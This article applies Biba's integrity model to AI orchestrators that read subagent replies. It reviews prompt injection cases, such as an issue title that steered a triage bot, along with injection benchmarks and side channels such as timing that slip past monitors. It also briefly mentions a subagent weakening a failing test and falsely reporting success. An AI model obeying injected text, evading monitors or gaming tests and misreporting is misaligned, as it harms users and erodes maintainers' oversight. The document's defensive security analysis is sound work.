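# Biba integrity and no-read-down rules for AI orchestrators that use subagent output

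## Orchestrators, subagents and levels of integrity

Biba integrity is a family of access rules for computer systems in which some data and programs deserve more trust than others. Kenneth Biba developed the rules in the 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, under contract to the US Air Force, and they appear in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The best known rule, "no read down", forbids a program from reading data that ranks below it. A program that reads corrupted data may go on to do corrupted work, with whatever powers it holds.

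The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that their output can run a command, edit a file or make a payment. Developers often arrange these agents in a hierarchy. An orchestrator at the top plans the task, delegates parts of it and holds the authority to take consequential actions. It starts a subagent for each delegated part and gives it fewer permissions than its own. If a subagent reads a web page that a stranger wrote, the stranger may influence what the subagent reports to the orchestrator, which is the agent that can do the most damage.

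### How a reply reaches the orchestrator

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this arrangement formally. A system consists of a set of agents A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, a tree with A₀ at its root, and a set of tools Tᵢ for each agent Aᵢ. If Aⱼ is a child of Aᵢ in the tree, Aᵢ may call Aⱼ as it would call a tool. The human user interacts only with A₀. For every other agent, the parent acts as the user and receives the agent's reply as the result of a tool call.

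Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, follows this pattern. According to Anthropic, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model uses to produce its next output). One built-in subagent, Explore, can search a codebase but has no tools for changing it. Subagents can start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation by default.

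According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator. A subagent may go through dozens of files and return a short summary. The main purpose is to save room in the orchestrator's context, but the summary still enters that context, in the same run of text as the user's request and the orchestrator's own instructions.

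Anthropic warns that text from files or web pages a subagent has read can contain instructions aimed at the main conversation. Claude Code therefore scans each subagent's final report before the parent model reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages and puts a warning line above certain suspicious patterns. Claude Code also adds a header stating that nothing in the report carries the user's authority. But the scan removes no text, and Anthropic tells developers not to treat it as a substitute for restricting what a subagent can access. The header is also just text the model reads, so its effectiveness depends on how well the model keeps track of who wrote what.

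### Why the model cannot reliably sort instructions from data

Prompt injection is text placed in data a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the attack direct when the user supplies the instructions, and indirect when an outsider plants them in a page, email or document the model later processes. Orchestrators that rely on subagents mainly face the indirect kind.

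*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Similarly, databases once ran commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine can never run a value as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges.

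Developers use special tags to mark whether each stretch of text came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give these roles different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model internally distinguishes roles by these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. They then applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed. The classifier mostly identified text that sounded like a user's message as the user's, even inside tags that marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this measured confusion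 was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

A theoretical argument points the same way, with a gap in the middle. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that this observer can reach is

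P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. With TV at 0.98, the observer still errs once in a hundred cases. That is an average, and an attacker doesn't have to write average text; he can look for wording that falls in the overlap.

How much this proves depends on whether the overlap exists. It does at the model's input, where the same word receives the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, the model can also use position and surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues are good evidence that current models have an overlap there too. Both works undermine any guarantee that relies on the model alone, though neither shows that every injection succeeds, and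 many fail.

### The reference monitor

Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt systems that enforce the separation by construction. Some of these would need a differently built model, such as one that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. But the exemption also covers systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, and developers can add that to a model they already have. A language model cannot deploy software by itself. It produces text that requests a deployment, and ordinary code carries the request out, so the mechanism can check the request before the code acts on it.

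Security engineers call this check a reference monitor. In the MITRE report, it decides on every access by a subject to an object. A subject is an active party that processes information, and an object is a passive container of it. In an agent hierarchy, the orchestrator and its subagents are subjects, while files, web pages, comments and stored replies are objects. The monitor must cover all accesses and be safe from tampering, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy faithfully.

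*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the idea to agents. The paper treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program, and argues that every security-relevant action should pass through the monitor before it happens. The monitor can then decide based on the requested action and the recorded origin of the data, without having to work out whether a paragraph is hostile. The researchers concede that even a monitor that enforces its policy perfectly may be enforcing one that doesn't express what the user wanted.

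Biba's definition of reading fits language models well. In his report, a subject "observes" information when the information can affect the subject's resulting state. Biba also counted executing a program as observation, because the subject gets its instructions by reading the program. Later processors can separate the two by blocking execution of anything in memory marked as data, but for a language model, reading a text and receiving instructions from it are the same operation.

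### Integrity and confidentiality

The monitor compares integrity levels. An integrity level ranks how far data or an agent can be trusted not to have come under improper influence, and the system records it in a label attached to that data or agent. The MITRE report uses the military's three classes (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) and combines them with compartments for areas such as logistics or budget control. Two levels, High and Low, are enough to show how the rules work.

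Biba counted a subsystem as having integrity if one could trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour, whatever the merits of that code. Integrity in this sense is separate from truth or quality, so a stranger's accurate bug report can still be Low, and code that a maintainer wrote and merged can be High despite containing a serious bug.

Biba graded an object by the harm that sabotaging it could do, while agent systems today mostly grade data by who could have written it. Both methods give a deployment script a high level, because sabotaging it would do great harm and so only maintainers may edit it. They disagree about a stranger's crash report, which can matter a great deal but comes from someone nobody has vetted. Grading by origin is more useful here because an orchestrator's problem is where its text came from.

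Confidentiality concerns who may see a piece of information, while integrity concerns who may have influenced it. The MITRE report illustrates the difference with a database of interstate transport routes. Programs of all kinds may read the database, and most of them do nothing critical, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single security level cannot express both requirements. The Bell–LaPadula model, which formalises military secrecy, forbids reading up and writing down. Biba's strictest policy reverses these rules and forbids reading down and writing up.

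Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 account of experimental protections for agents, keeps separate labels for integrity and confidentiality. In one of its cases, which involves only confidentiality and no attack, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't cleared to see the figures, has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply that draws on both may therefore go only to Alex, and the system stops the agent from sending it to Marco.

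In Microsoft's other case, an outsider opens an issue in a public code repository. Anyone may read the issue, so reading it reveals no secret. But the issue asks for information from a private repository, and an agent with access to both repositories may fetch that information and post it in public. The important fact about the issue is that a stranger wrote it. Microsoft's policy engine blocks the post because the agent's context by then carries two labels, "untrusted" and "private".

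Integrity does not mirror confidentiality exactly. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* point out that a subject cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without having read any. A language model does this when it invents a version number. Labels on incoming text cannot prevent such internal failures, which Biba left to program verification. His rules deal with corruption from outside, and he offered three policies for data that ranks below its reader. The reader can refuse the data, read it and drop to the data's level, or read it, keep its own level and take responsibility for checking the data.

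### A release orchestrator with ten jobs

The maintainers of an open-source project might set up a release orchestrator that can merge code and deploy new versions to users, with subagents that can do neither. Apart from passwords and keys, almost everything the orchestrator handles is already public, so nearly all the risk is to integrity rather than confidentiality.

High covers the maintainers' instructions and the merged code. Low covers anything an outsider can write, such as comments, bug reports and public web pages. GitHub, which hosts many such projects, already offers a finer scale for its own agents. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks merged code highest, followed by material from a project's owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and then from people with no history in the project. High corresponds roughly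 to the top two ranks. Content from blocked users is always removed. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, software removes everything below a chosen rank before the agent sees any content. By default, agents on public repositories see only the top two ranks, but the maintenance agent in the example has a lower cutoff because it needs to see issues from outside contributors.

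A privileged action is a tool call, such as a merge or a deployment, that changes something of High integrity. The orchestrator delegates ten jobs, in proportions chosen to make counting easy.

| Jobs | What the subagents read | What the orchestrator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Four code jobs | Merged code only (High) | Takes a privileged action |
| Three summary jobs | Public comments (Low) | Posts the summary where anyone may post |
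| Two version jobs | A public page (Low) | Uses a version number from the page in a privileged change |
| One rollback job | Public crash reports (Low) | Rolls a release back if the reports say that it crashes |

Outsiders have a different kind of influence in each of the last three rows. In the summary jobs, they can affect only the wording of a post, in a place where they could have posted anyway. In the version jobs, the maintainers have already decided on the change, and the public page supplies one value for it, such as which release of a library to use. Outsiders have the most influence in the rollback job, where their reports determine whether a privileged action happens at all. That job is still sensible, because the people who know that a release crashes are the people running it, and most of them are strangers to the project.

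Open-source releases have already suffered an attack of this general sort. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline was available for about eight hours on 17 February 2026. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account that traces the attack to an issue title whose instructions an AI triage bot read and followed. That bot could act on the text itself. The release orchestrator's subagents cannot, since the monitor would block them from merging or deploying. They can only send a few sentences back to an agent that can merge and deploy, which leaves open whether those sentences can cause a deployment.

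## Why a restricted subagent's output might count as low-integrity data

Taking merge and deployment rights away from a subagent looks like a complete defence. The case for labelling its replies Low all the same has four premises:

1. Text that a subagent reads can steer it.
2. The subagent's reply can carry that influence.
3. The reply can steer the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator has authority that the subagent lacks.

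If these conditions all hold, limiting the subagent's permissions does not by itself limit the harm that its inputs can do. Let S be the set of actions that the reference monitor allows the subagent, and O the set that it allows the orchestrator. A stranger who controls what the subagent reads can cause, at worst, any action in S. If the subagent's reply can steer the orchestrator, he can cause any action in S ∪ O. Even if developers shrink S to nothing, he can still cause the deployment, which is in O.

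The words "at worst" matter because each of the first three premises is about something that can happen, and a sceptic may answer that with good models it hardly ever does.

### How well models resist injection

AI labs publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and recent rates are low. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 included prompt injection tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Earlier Claude models did worse in some settings. The table lists their figures, from Anthropic and the news site VentureBeat, alongside results from a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

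| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% (1.4% with improved safeguards) |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |

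The Opus 4.5 row gives the share of individual attacks that worked, while the Opus 4.6 rows give the chance of at least one success within the attempts allowed, so the two are not comparable. The Opus 4.6 rows do show that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight attempts. Reaching that level took far more attempts, which suggests that attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and only after many attempts in others. Anyone who can open an issue in a public repository can make repeated attempts by opening more.

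Even the clean result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, doesn't rule out some risk. If those scenarios were a random sample of all the attacks the model will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, though, and these tests don't cover every kind of attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next. Comparisons between laboratories are even less reliable. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differ on which injection tests they use. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the injection problem.

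A low rate of successful prompt injection reduces the expected harm, and maintainers may reasonably decide that a small risk on a minor job doesn't justify a burdensome rule. But a stranger's text still isn't high-integrity data, because injected instructions succeed 2% of the time, or at whatever rate the next model turns out to have.

Outsiders can also steer an orchestrator without giving any instructions, which injection tests hardly cover. Suppose that a dozen strangers falsely report that the latest release crashes. A subagent with perfect resistance to injection reads their reports and accurately tells the orchestrator that a dozen users say the release crashes. The orchestrator then rolls back the release, as the strangers wanted, even though the subagent did its job correctly.

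Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found a similar problem in a simulated smart home. They tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any outside text comes in. The owner asked the agent to give a family member access to the house, using the identity number in a recent message. The calls ran in the planned sequence, but injected text in the message changed the number, and the system let in somebody else. A false number without any injected text would have had the same effect.

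### What survives a subagent's summary

The subagent usually writes a reply instead of forwarding the page it has read. A short summary surely removes the influence of the page's author sometimes, but that influence can also reach the orchestrator intact.

In another demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a search agent had no tool for opening doors, while a smart-lock agent in the same system did. A malicious search agent got the lock agent to open the front door whenever the user searched the web. An honest search agent that had only read a page with injected text could cause the same thing. Ji and colleagues reproduced these attacks on other multi-agent frameworks. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that one agent can influence another this way but not how often it happens. The lock agent was the search agent's peer rather than its parent, but it resembled an orchestrator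 in the relevant respect because it held the dangerous tool.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which a Supervisor routes each task, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 36 legitimate and 24 unsafe, three times. In the relevant experiment, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the Validator judged the Researcher's summary without knowing where the material came from.

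The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, which by itself counts against the argument. But it also rejected 59% of the legitimate tasks in one configuration and 49% in another, apparently because it treated the fake approval as a warning sign. The configurations differ only in a check that comes after the Validator, and Safin and colleagues attribute the gap to variation in the Validator's judgment. When they added a filter that removed the fake approval from the summary, rejections of legitimate tasks fell from 49% to 7%. The stranger's sentence had survived the Researcher's summary and made the Validator more likely to refuse legitimate tasks.

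That is still influence, and it can do harm. If a planted sentence in a bug report can hold up half of a project's releases, it can hold up the one that fixes a security hole. The study is limited because it used a single open-weight model and a conspicuous fake approval. Safin and colleagues expect that more plausible text might get past the Validator. With the filter on and the conspicuous claim gone, the Validator approved unsafe tasks in three of 72 trials, or about 4%.

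The abstract also reports an attack that reached execution in 100% of undefended trials. For that attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forges an approval without calling a language model. The result shows that an Executor with no check of its own will act on a forged approval, but it doesn't show how readily one model accepts another model's output.

### Whose advice the orchestrator follows

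An orchestrator delegates a question because it intends to use the answer, so a subagent's reply can almost certainly steer it on the subject the subagent investigated. The interesting question is how critically the orchestrator weighs the reply.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called TrustFork. Each of its 1,890 tasks contains a risk, such as a malicious add-on or an injected web page, and gives the orchestrator four subagents. One has private instructions to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek authority for itself. The other three stay loyal to the user. The orchestrator cannot change files directly, so it acts by deciding whose advice to take and which subagent may act. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators, in 16 combinations of model and agent software, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

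In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time. This figure is an unweighted average of 16 rates ranging from 48.0% to 100%. The benchmark reports 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96. The 72% figure does not measure actual damage. Under one of the three agent programs, Moonshot's two Kimi models kept following the contradicted subagent most often but had the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task.

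Orchestrators often see nothing that contradicts a subagent's output. When they were free to choose how many subagents to consult, they had no evidence against any of the responses in 73.2% of tasks. A hierarchy that sends one subagent to each job, as the release orchestrator does, will usually lack such evidence too. Second opinions helped less than one might hope. In tasks where orchestrators had to consult all four subagents and one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome 25.0% of the time.

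The risky subagent's motives made little difference. Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, the risk spread in 29.2% when the subagent was pursuing the attack and in 26.2% when it was only ignoring the danger. An integrity rule suits this case because applying it doesn't require distinguishing a hostile subagent from a credulous one.

The orchestrators also responded to labels that had nothing to do with the evidence. Each subagent displays an identity, which may include its model's name, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the set of subagents changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole increase. But other cues had effects in the same direction.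 Swapping the displayed model names raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9% even after contradicting evidence had arrived.

Multiplying these percentages by the system-card rates would not give an overall risk, because TrustFork starts with a subagent that already has a bad goal and so assumes the first premise. It does show that current orchestrators are poor at discounting bad advice from subagents, and that they can trust a subagent for bad reasons. A correction also has to come early. When all four subagents had reported and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards.

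### What narrower permissions achieve

The fourth premise is true in most hierarchies because developers restrict subagents on purpose, and with good reason. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent that had inherited its parent's full credentials could take all 8,100. With credentials limited to its own task, it could take an average of 1.5. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

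The simulation measures S, the subagent's own reach, by counting tool calls, which don't include replies to the orchestrator. It used no language model, so the result doesn't show whether the orchestrator would believe a reply. Narrow permissions prevent a web page from triggering a deployment directly through the subagent, but the page can still influence the deployment through the subagent's reply. The permissions are still useful because the remaining influence has to pass through that reply, where a monitor can label it.

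The premise fails in some arrangements. If the orchestrator can only draft changes and a maintainer performs every merge and deployment, a steered orchestrator can do little more than a steered subagent, and the maintainer has to decide whether to trust the drafts. The premise still holds for the three summary jobs, even though the orchestrator only posts the result where any outsider could have posted it. The orchestrator can still deploy after reading a summary, and text in the reply could push it towards an unrelated deployment. The possible effects of a reply depend on everything the orchestrator is allowed to do after reading it, so the subagent's job is a poor guide to them.

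### Contamination without an attacker

In the cases so far, the problem started with an outsider, even when the subagent was honest. But problems could also start with the agents themselves. One possible source is reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

If seeing another agent cheat successfully makes an agent more willing to cheat, bad conduct can spread through a hierarchy without any hostile text. The harm would then not depend on the first premise.

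An integrity rule would be poorly suited to stopping this. Suppose a subagent on one of the four code jobs reads only merged code, weakens a failing test until it passes, and reports success. As with the invented version number, the corruption started inside the system, so a label based on origin is High. The orchestrator reads the reply and may pick up the method. Maintainers could label as Low every reply from an agent they have caught cheating, but this works only if they detect the cheating.

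### What sets the level of a reply

A subagent can have a lower integrity level than its orchestrator even when both are the same model. The level applies to a running agent and everything in its context, not to the weights alone. The orchestrator has read the maintainers' instructions and the merged code, while the subagent has read a page written by a stranger. If the orchestrator had read that page itself, it would deserve no more trust than the subagent.

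Shared weights are, if anything, a reason for more caution, because wording that persuades one copy of a model has a fair chance of persuading another. The results from Mao and colleagues are consistent with this. The risky response was still preferred in 24.0% of cases after a correction from a subagent of the same model family, against 3.3% after a correction from another family. In mixed-family pools, orchestrators also gave subagents of their own family a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. When the researchers had the system certify that displayed identities were genuine, the harm scores of the one orchestrator they tested rose in all three agent programs, though only slightly in one. Such a certificate establishes which model wrote a reply, but not what that model had read, which is what an integrity label is meant to reflect.

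The opposite worry is that the rule condemns every restricted subagent, including one that has read only High data. It would, if a subagent's level followed from its rank in the hierarchy. Under the rule that the four premises support, the level follows from influence:

level(reply) = min(level of the instructions, levels of everything the subagent read),

where Low ranks below High. Permissions do not appear in the formula, and neither does ability. A weak, tightly restricted model that summarises merged code produces a High reply, possibly a bad one. The strongest model available produces a Low reply once it has read a public web page. Of the release orchestrator's ten jobs, the four code jobs return High replies and the other six return Low ones.

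SEAgent, a defence built by Ji and colleagues, considers both an agent's source and the path that information has taken. It gives each agent a fixed label according to whether the agent comes from a verified source. Their example of an honest search agent shows that this label is not enough, because an agent from a trustworthy source can still read untrustworthy content. For indirect injection, SEAgent therefore checks the information's path. If the path began at an external tool with unfiltered output, the system blocks certain consequential tool calls at the end of it, regardless of which agents handled the information along the way.

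The minimum is a cautious rule. A subagent may read forty files of merged code and one public page, base its whole answer on the code, and still return a Low reply, because nobody can easily show that the page had no effect. Someone outside the model also has to assign the labels and keep them accurate. The formula includes the instructions because an orchestrator that has read a Low reply may then write instructions influenced by whoever wrote the public page, even for a subagent that reads only merged code. One Low reply can therefore lower the integrity of every job the orchestrator delegates afterwards.

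## Strict integrity: the orchestrator may not read Low output

One way to keep a Low reply from affecting everything the orchestrator does afterwards is to stop the orchestrator from reading it. Biba's strict integrity policy does this, with a fixed level for every subject and object. His April 1977 report revises a 1975 MITRE version. *Biba Model* (Millen, 2011) notes that strict integrity, one of several policies in the report, is the one that became known as the Biba model. In the MITRE report, Biba recommended strict integrity over the alternatives because it gave the greatest practicable protection, and because a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest to enforce with certainty.

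### The three axioms

Let s be a subject, o an object, and il(x) the integrity level of x. The policy has three axioms, numbered as in Biba's report.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.6 | s observes o ⇒ il(s) ≤ il(o) | A subject may read only objects at its own level or above (no read down) |
| A3.7 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may change only objects at its own level or below (no write up) |
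| A3.8 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may start or signal only subjects at its own level or below |

The release orchestrator is High, and a subagent that reads public pages is Low. The orchestrator may start that subagent and send it instructions, but may not read its output. The subagent may read anything, including merged code, but may change only Low objects. The axioms allow the orchestrator to include a password in its instructions, so preventing that requires a separate confidentiality rule.

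Because levels are fixed, the system must choose a subagent's level before the subagent starts. A subagent that starts High can never open a public page, so its reply is High without anyone needing to check what it read. A subagent that starts Low produces Low replies even if it reads only merged code.

### Why no chain of reads and writes leads upward

Each axiom covers a single access, but an attacker may need several. For example, a stranger writes a comment, one agent copies it into a file, and another agent uses the file to write a deployment script. To cover such chains, Biba defined an information transfer path, which consists of a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ such that each sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁.

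His theorem T3.2 concerns any such path. Under strict integrity, if a path runs from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof is short:

1. Take any step i on the path. Subject sᵢ observes oᵢ, so A3.6 gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. The same subject modifies oᵢ₊₁, so A3.7 gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
3. The relation ≤ is transitive, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). No single step goes up.
4. Joining the steps from i = 1 to i = n gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁).

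If the comment is Low and the deployment script is High, no path can lead from the comment to the script, however many agents and files lie in between. The proof depends only on which accesses the monitor allows, not on how well the agents behave, so it holds even if a subagent follows an injected instruction completely.

The theorem depends on the levels being right, as Biba pointed out, and on every route between agents being an object in the model. His definition of a path doesn't cover one subject influencing another without an object in between. A3.8 closes the most obvious gap by stopping a Low subject from activating a High one. Other gaps depend on what the designer counts as a read.

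### Which signals count as a read

An orchestrator that calls a subagent normally sends a request, waits and gets a result. Biba's invocation covers only the one-way request, and in general he required that the invoking subject not learn whether the request succeeded. To return a result, the invoked subject must invoke its caller, so each needs permission to invoke the other. By A3.8, this requires both il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) and il(s₁) ≤ il(s₂), so the two levels must be equal. A High orchestrator can therefore call a High subagent and wait for the result, but it can only send requests to a Low subagent and cannot receive results from it.

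The orchestrator reads Low data when it reads the text of a Low subagent's reply. Under Biba's definition of observation, any other signal from the subagent also counts as a read if different Low data could have produced a different signal.

Strict integrity bars the orchestrator from reading Low output even when the output contains no instructions. False crash reports can influence the orchestrator's decisions without telling it to do anything, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls attacks of this kind "judgment manipulation". A subagent that may answer only "crashes" or "does not crash" cannot pass on an injected paragraph, but its answer can still determine whether a release stays up.

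The rule also applies to shared files. A file that the Low subagent has written is Low, so the orchestrator may not read it. Biba also treated directories as objects. A process may search a directory or check its status only if the directory's level is at least the process's own. Listing the filenames in a Low folder therefore counts as a read, and the orchestrator may not do it. This strictness makes sense for a language model because a filename is text and can contain an instruction.

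Error messages often quote the input that caused them. Even a bare failure code depends on Low data if an outsider can make the job fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that CaMeL's designers demonstrated a leak through an exception that an attacker triggers and discussed another through timing. Their concern was leaked secrets, but the same exception or delay can also let an outsider influence an orchestrator that reacts to it.

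The remaining channels are completion signals and timing, which carry little information. Engineers sometimes tolerate a leak of secrets if it is slow enough, but that reasoning transfers badly to integrity, because the whole decision in the rollback job is one bit. If the subagent finishes in one minute when the reports describe a crash and in ten minutes otherwise, an orchestrator that has noticed the pattern can infer from the elapsed time whether the reports describe a crash.

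A strict design can still give the orchestrator an acknowledgment. The monitor can send it when it accepts the request, before the subagent has read anything. The orchestrator can then move on after a fixed time, whether or not the subagent has finished. Low data cannot change either event. Deployed systems rarely go this far, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* puts side channels and covert channels outside its threat model. Excluding them is defensible for most projects, since an attacker cannot use a delay to argue for an unrelated deployment, as they could with a paragraph of text. But it is safe only if the orchestrator's instructions do not make its actions depend on when, or whether, a Low subagent finishes.

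### The rollback job under strict integrity

In the rollback job, a subagent reads public crash reports and the orchestrator withdraws the release if they show that it crashes. Strict integrity allows the first half:

1. The orchestrator starts the subagent. A3.8 requires Low ≤ High, which holds.
2. The subagent reads the crash reports. A3.6 requires Low ≤ Low, which holds.
3. The subagent writes its findings to a file. By A3.7 the file must be Low.
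4. The orchestrator tries to open the file. A3.6 requires High ≤ Low, which is false, and the monitor refuses.

The orchestrator can order the investigation but may not learn the result. The subagent cannot get around the refusal by signalling the orchestrator or rolling the release back itself, because either would again require High ≤ Low. Adding more files or helper agents would not work either, because success would require a path from the crash reports to the released software, and T3.2 rules out all such paths.

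A practical advantage of the policy is that a refused read leaves the orchestrator High and able to continue with its next job, so Biba considered recovery simple. The drawback, in his words, is "making many objects inaccessible".

The maintainers can get the decision made in two ways. They can look for High evidence of the same fact, for instance by having a High subagent run the release on the project's own machines with the project's own tests. That works if the crash happens there, but many crashes happen only on other people's hardware. Or the Low subagent can post its findings in a public thread, where a maintainer reads them and orders the rollback. Biba gave each person a range of integrity levels, so a maintainer may read at Low and then give instructions at High. The information still moves from Low to High, but it passes through the maintainer's mind, which the monitor can't control,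 so the maintainer has to check the findings.

The summary jobs can still be done if they are rearranged. The orchestrator cannot read a summary of public comments and post it, but the subagent can post it directly, because A3.7 lets a Low subject write to a Low destination. Biba's rules allow the subagent to have the posting tool it needs. The dual-LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, does not, because it gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also lets a subagent keep its tools after it has read untrusted data, but each tool checks the subagent's current label before acting. One subagent in the paper drafts a direct message and returns it in a sealed form that the outer agent can send on without reading.

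Under Biba's principle of least privilege, a subject should have the lowest integrity level that still lets it do its work. Posting summaries needs no authority over releases, so the maintainers could give the three summary jobs to a separate Low orchestrator that cannot merge or deploy. That orchestrator could read its subagents' replies because they are also Low.

The summaries are still untrustworthy. A planted comment may lead the subagent to post something false, and the axioms permit this because they do not protect Low objects from Low subjects. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading text among the harms that remain even when a monitor controls every action perfectly. Readers of the thread have to treat the summary as they would any stranger's post.

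### Who assigns the labels

T3.2 is a theorem about labels, which somebody has to assign. Narisetty and colleagues call this assignment the trusted base of the whole approach and find it under-specified in every system they surveyed. Three methods are common. Labelling by author gives a text the level of the account that posted it. Labelling by source gives it the level of the place it came from, such as a public issue tracker. The third method gives an agent's output the lowest level among everything the agent read, and labels text written by people according to its author. The table applies these methods to four texts that the release orchestrator might encounter.

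| Text | By author | By source | By everything read | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from the project's own subagent, which has read a public page | High | High | Low | Low |
| Trusted bot's update request, quoting another project's release notes | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Maintainer's own comment in a public thread | High | Low | High | High |
| Maintainer's instruction with a stranger's email pasted in | High | High | High | Low |

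Only the third method gets the first row right, and that row is the reason for labelling subagents' replies. Narisetty and colleagues avoid the other two methods' mistake by treating other agents' earlier outputs and stored memory as untrusted in their threat model. That is safe, but it also discards the replies of subagents that read only merged code.

Tracking everything an agent has read requires a reliable record. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a memory system whose rules it traces to Biba's no read down. The system binds an item's authority to its origin instead of its recorded lineage, because the paper's attack manipulates the lineage. Such an attack is a serious problem for any record that relies on the model's account of which sources it used. It is less of a problem for a monitor that logs every item entering the subagent's context and gives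 the output the lowest integrity level among them, since that label doesn't depend on the model's account. Using the lowest level also avoids a problem that Narisetty and colleagues raise for finer tracking. A monitor that handles only tool inputs and outputs cannot follow how a model's reasoning turned Low text into a respectable-looking argument.

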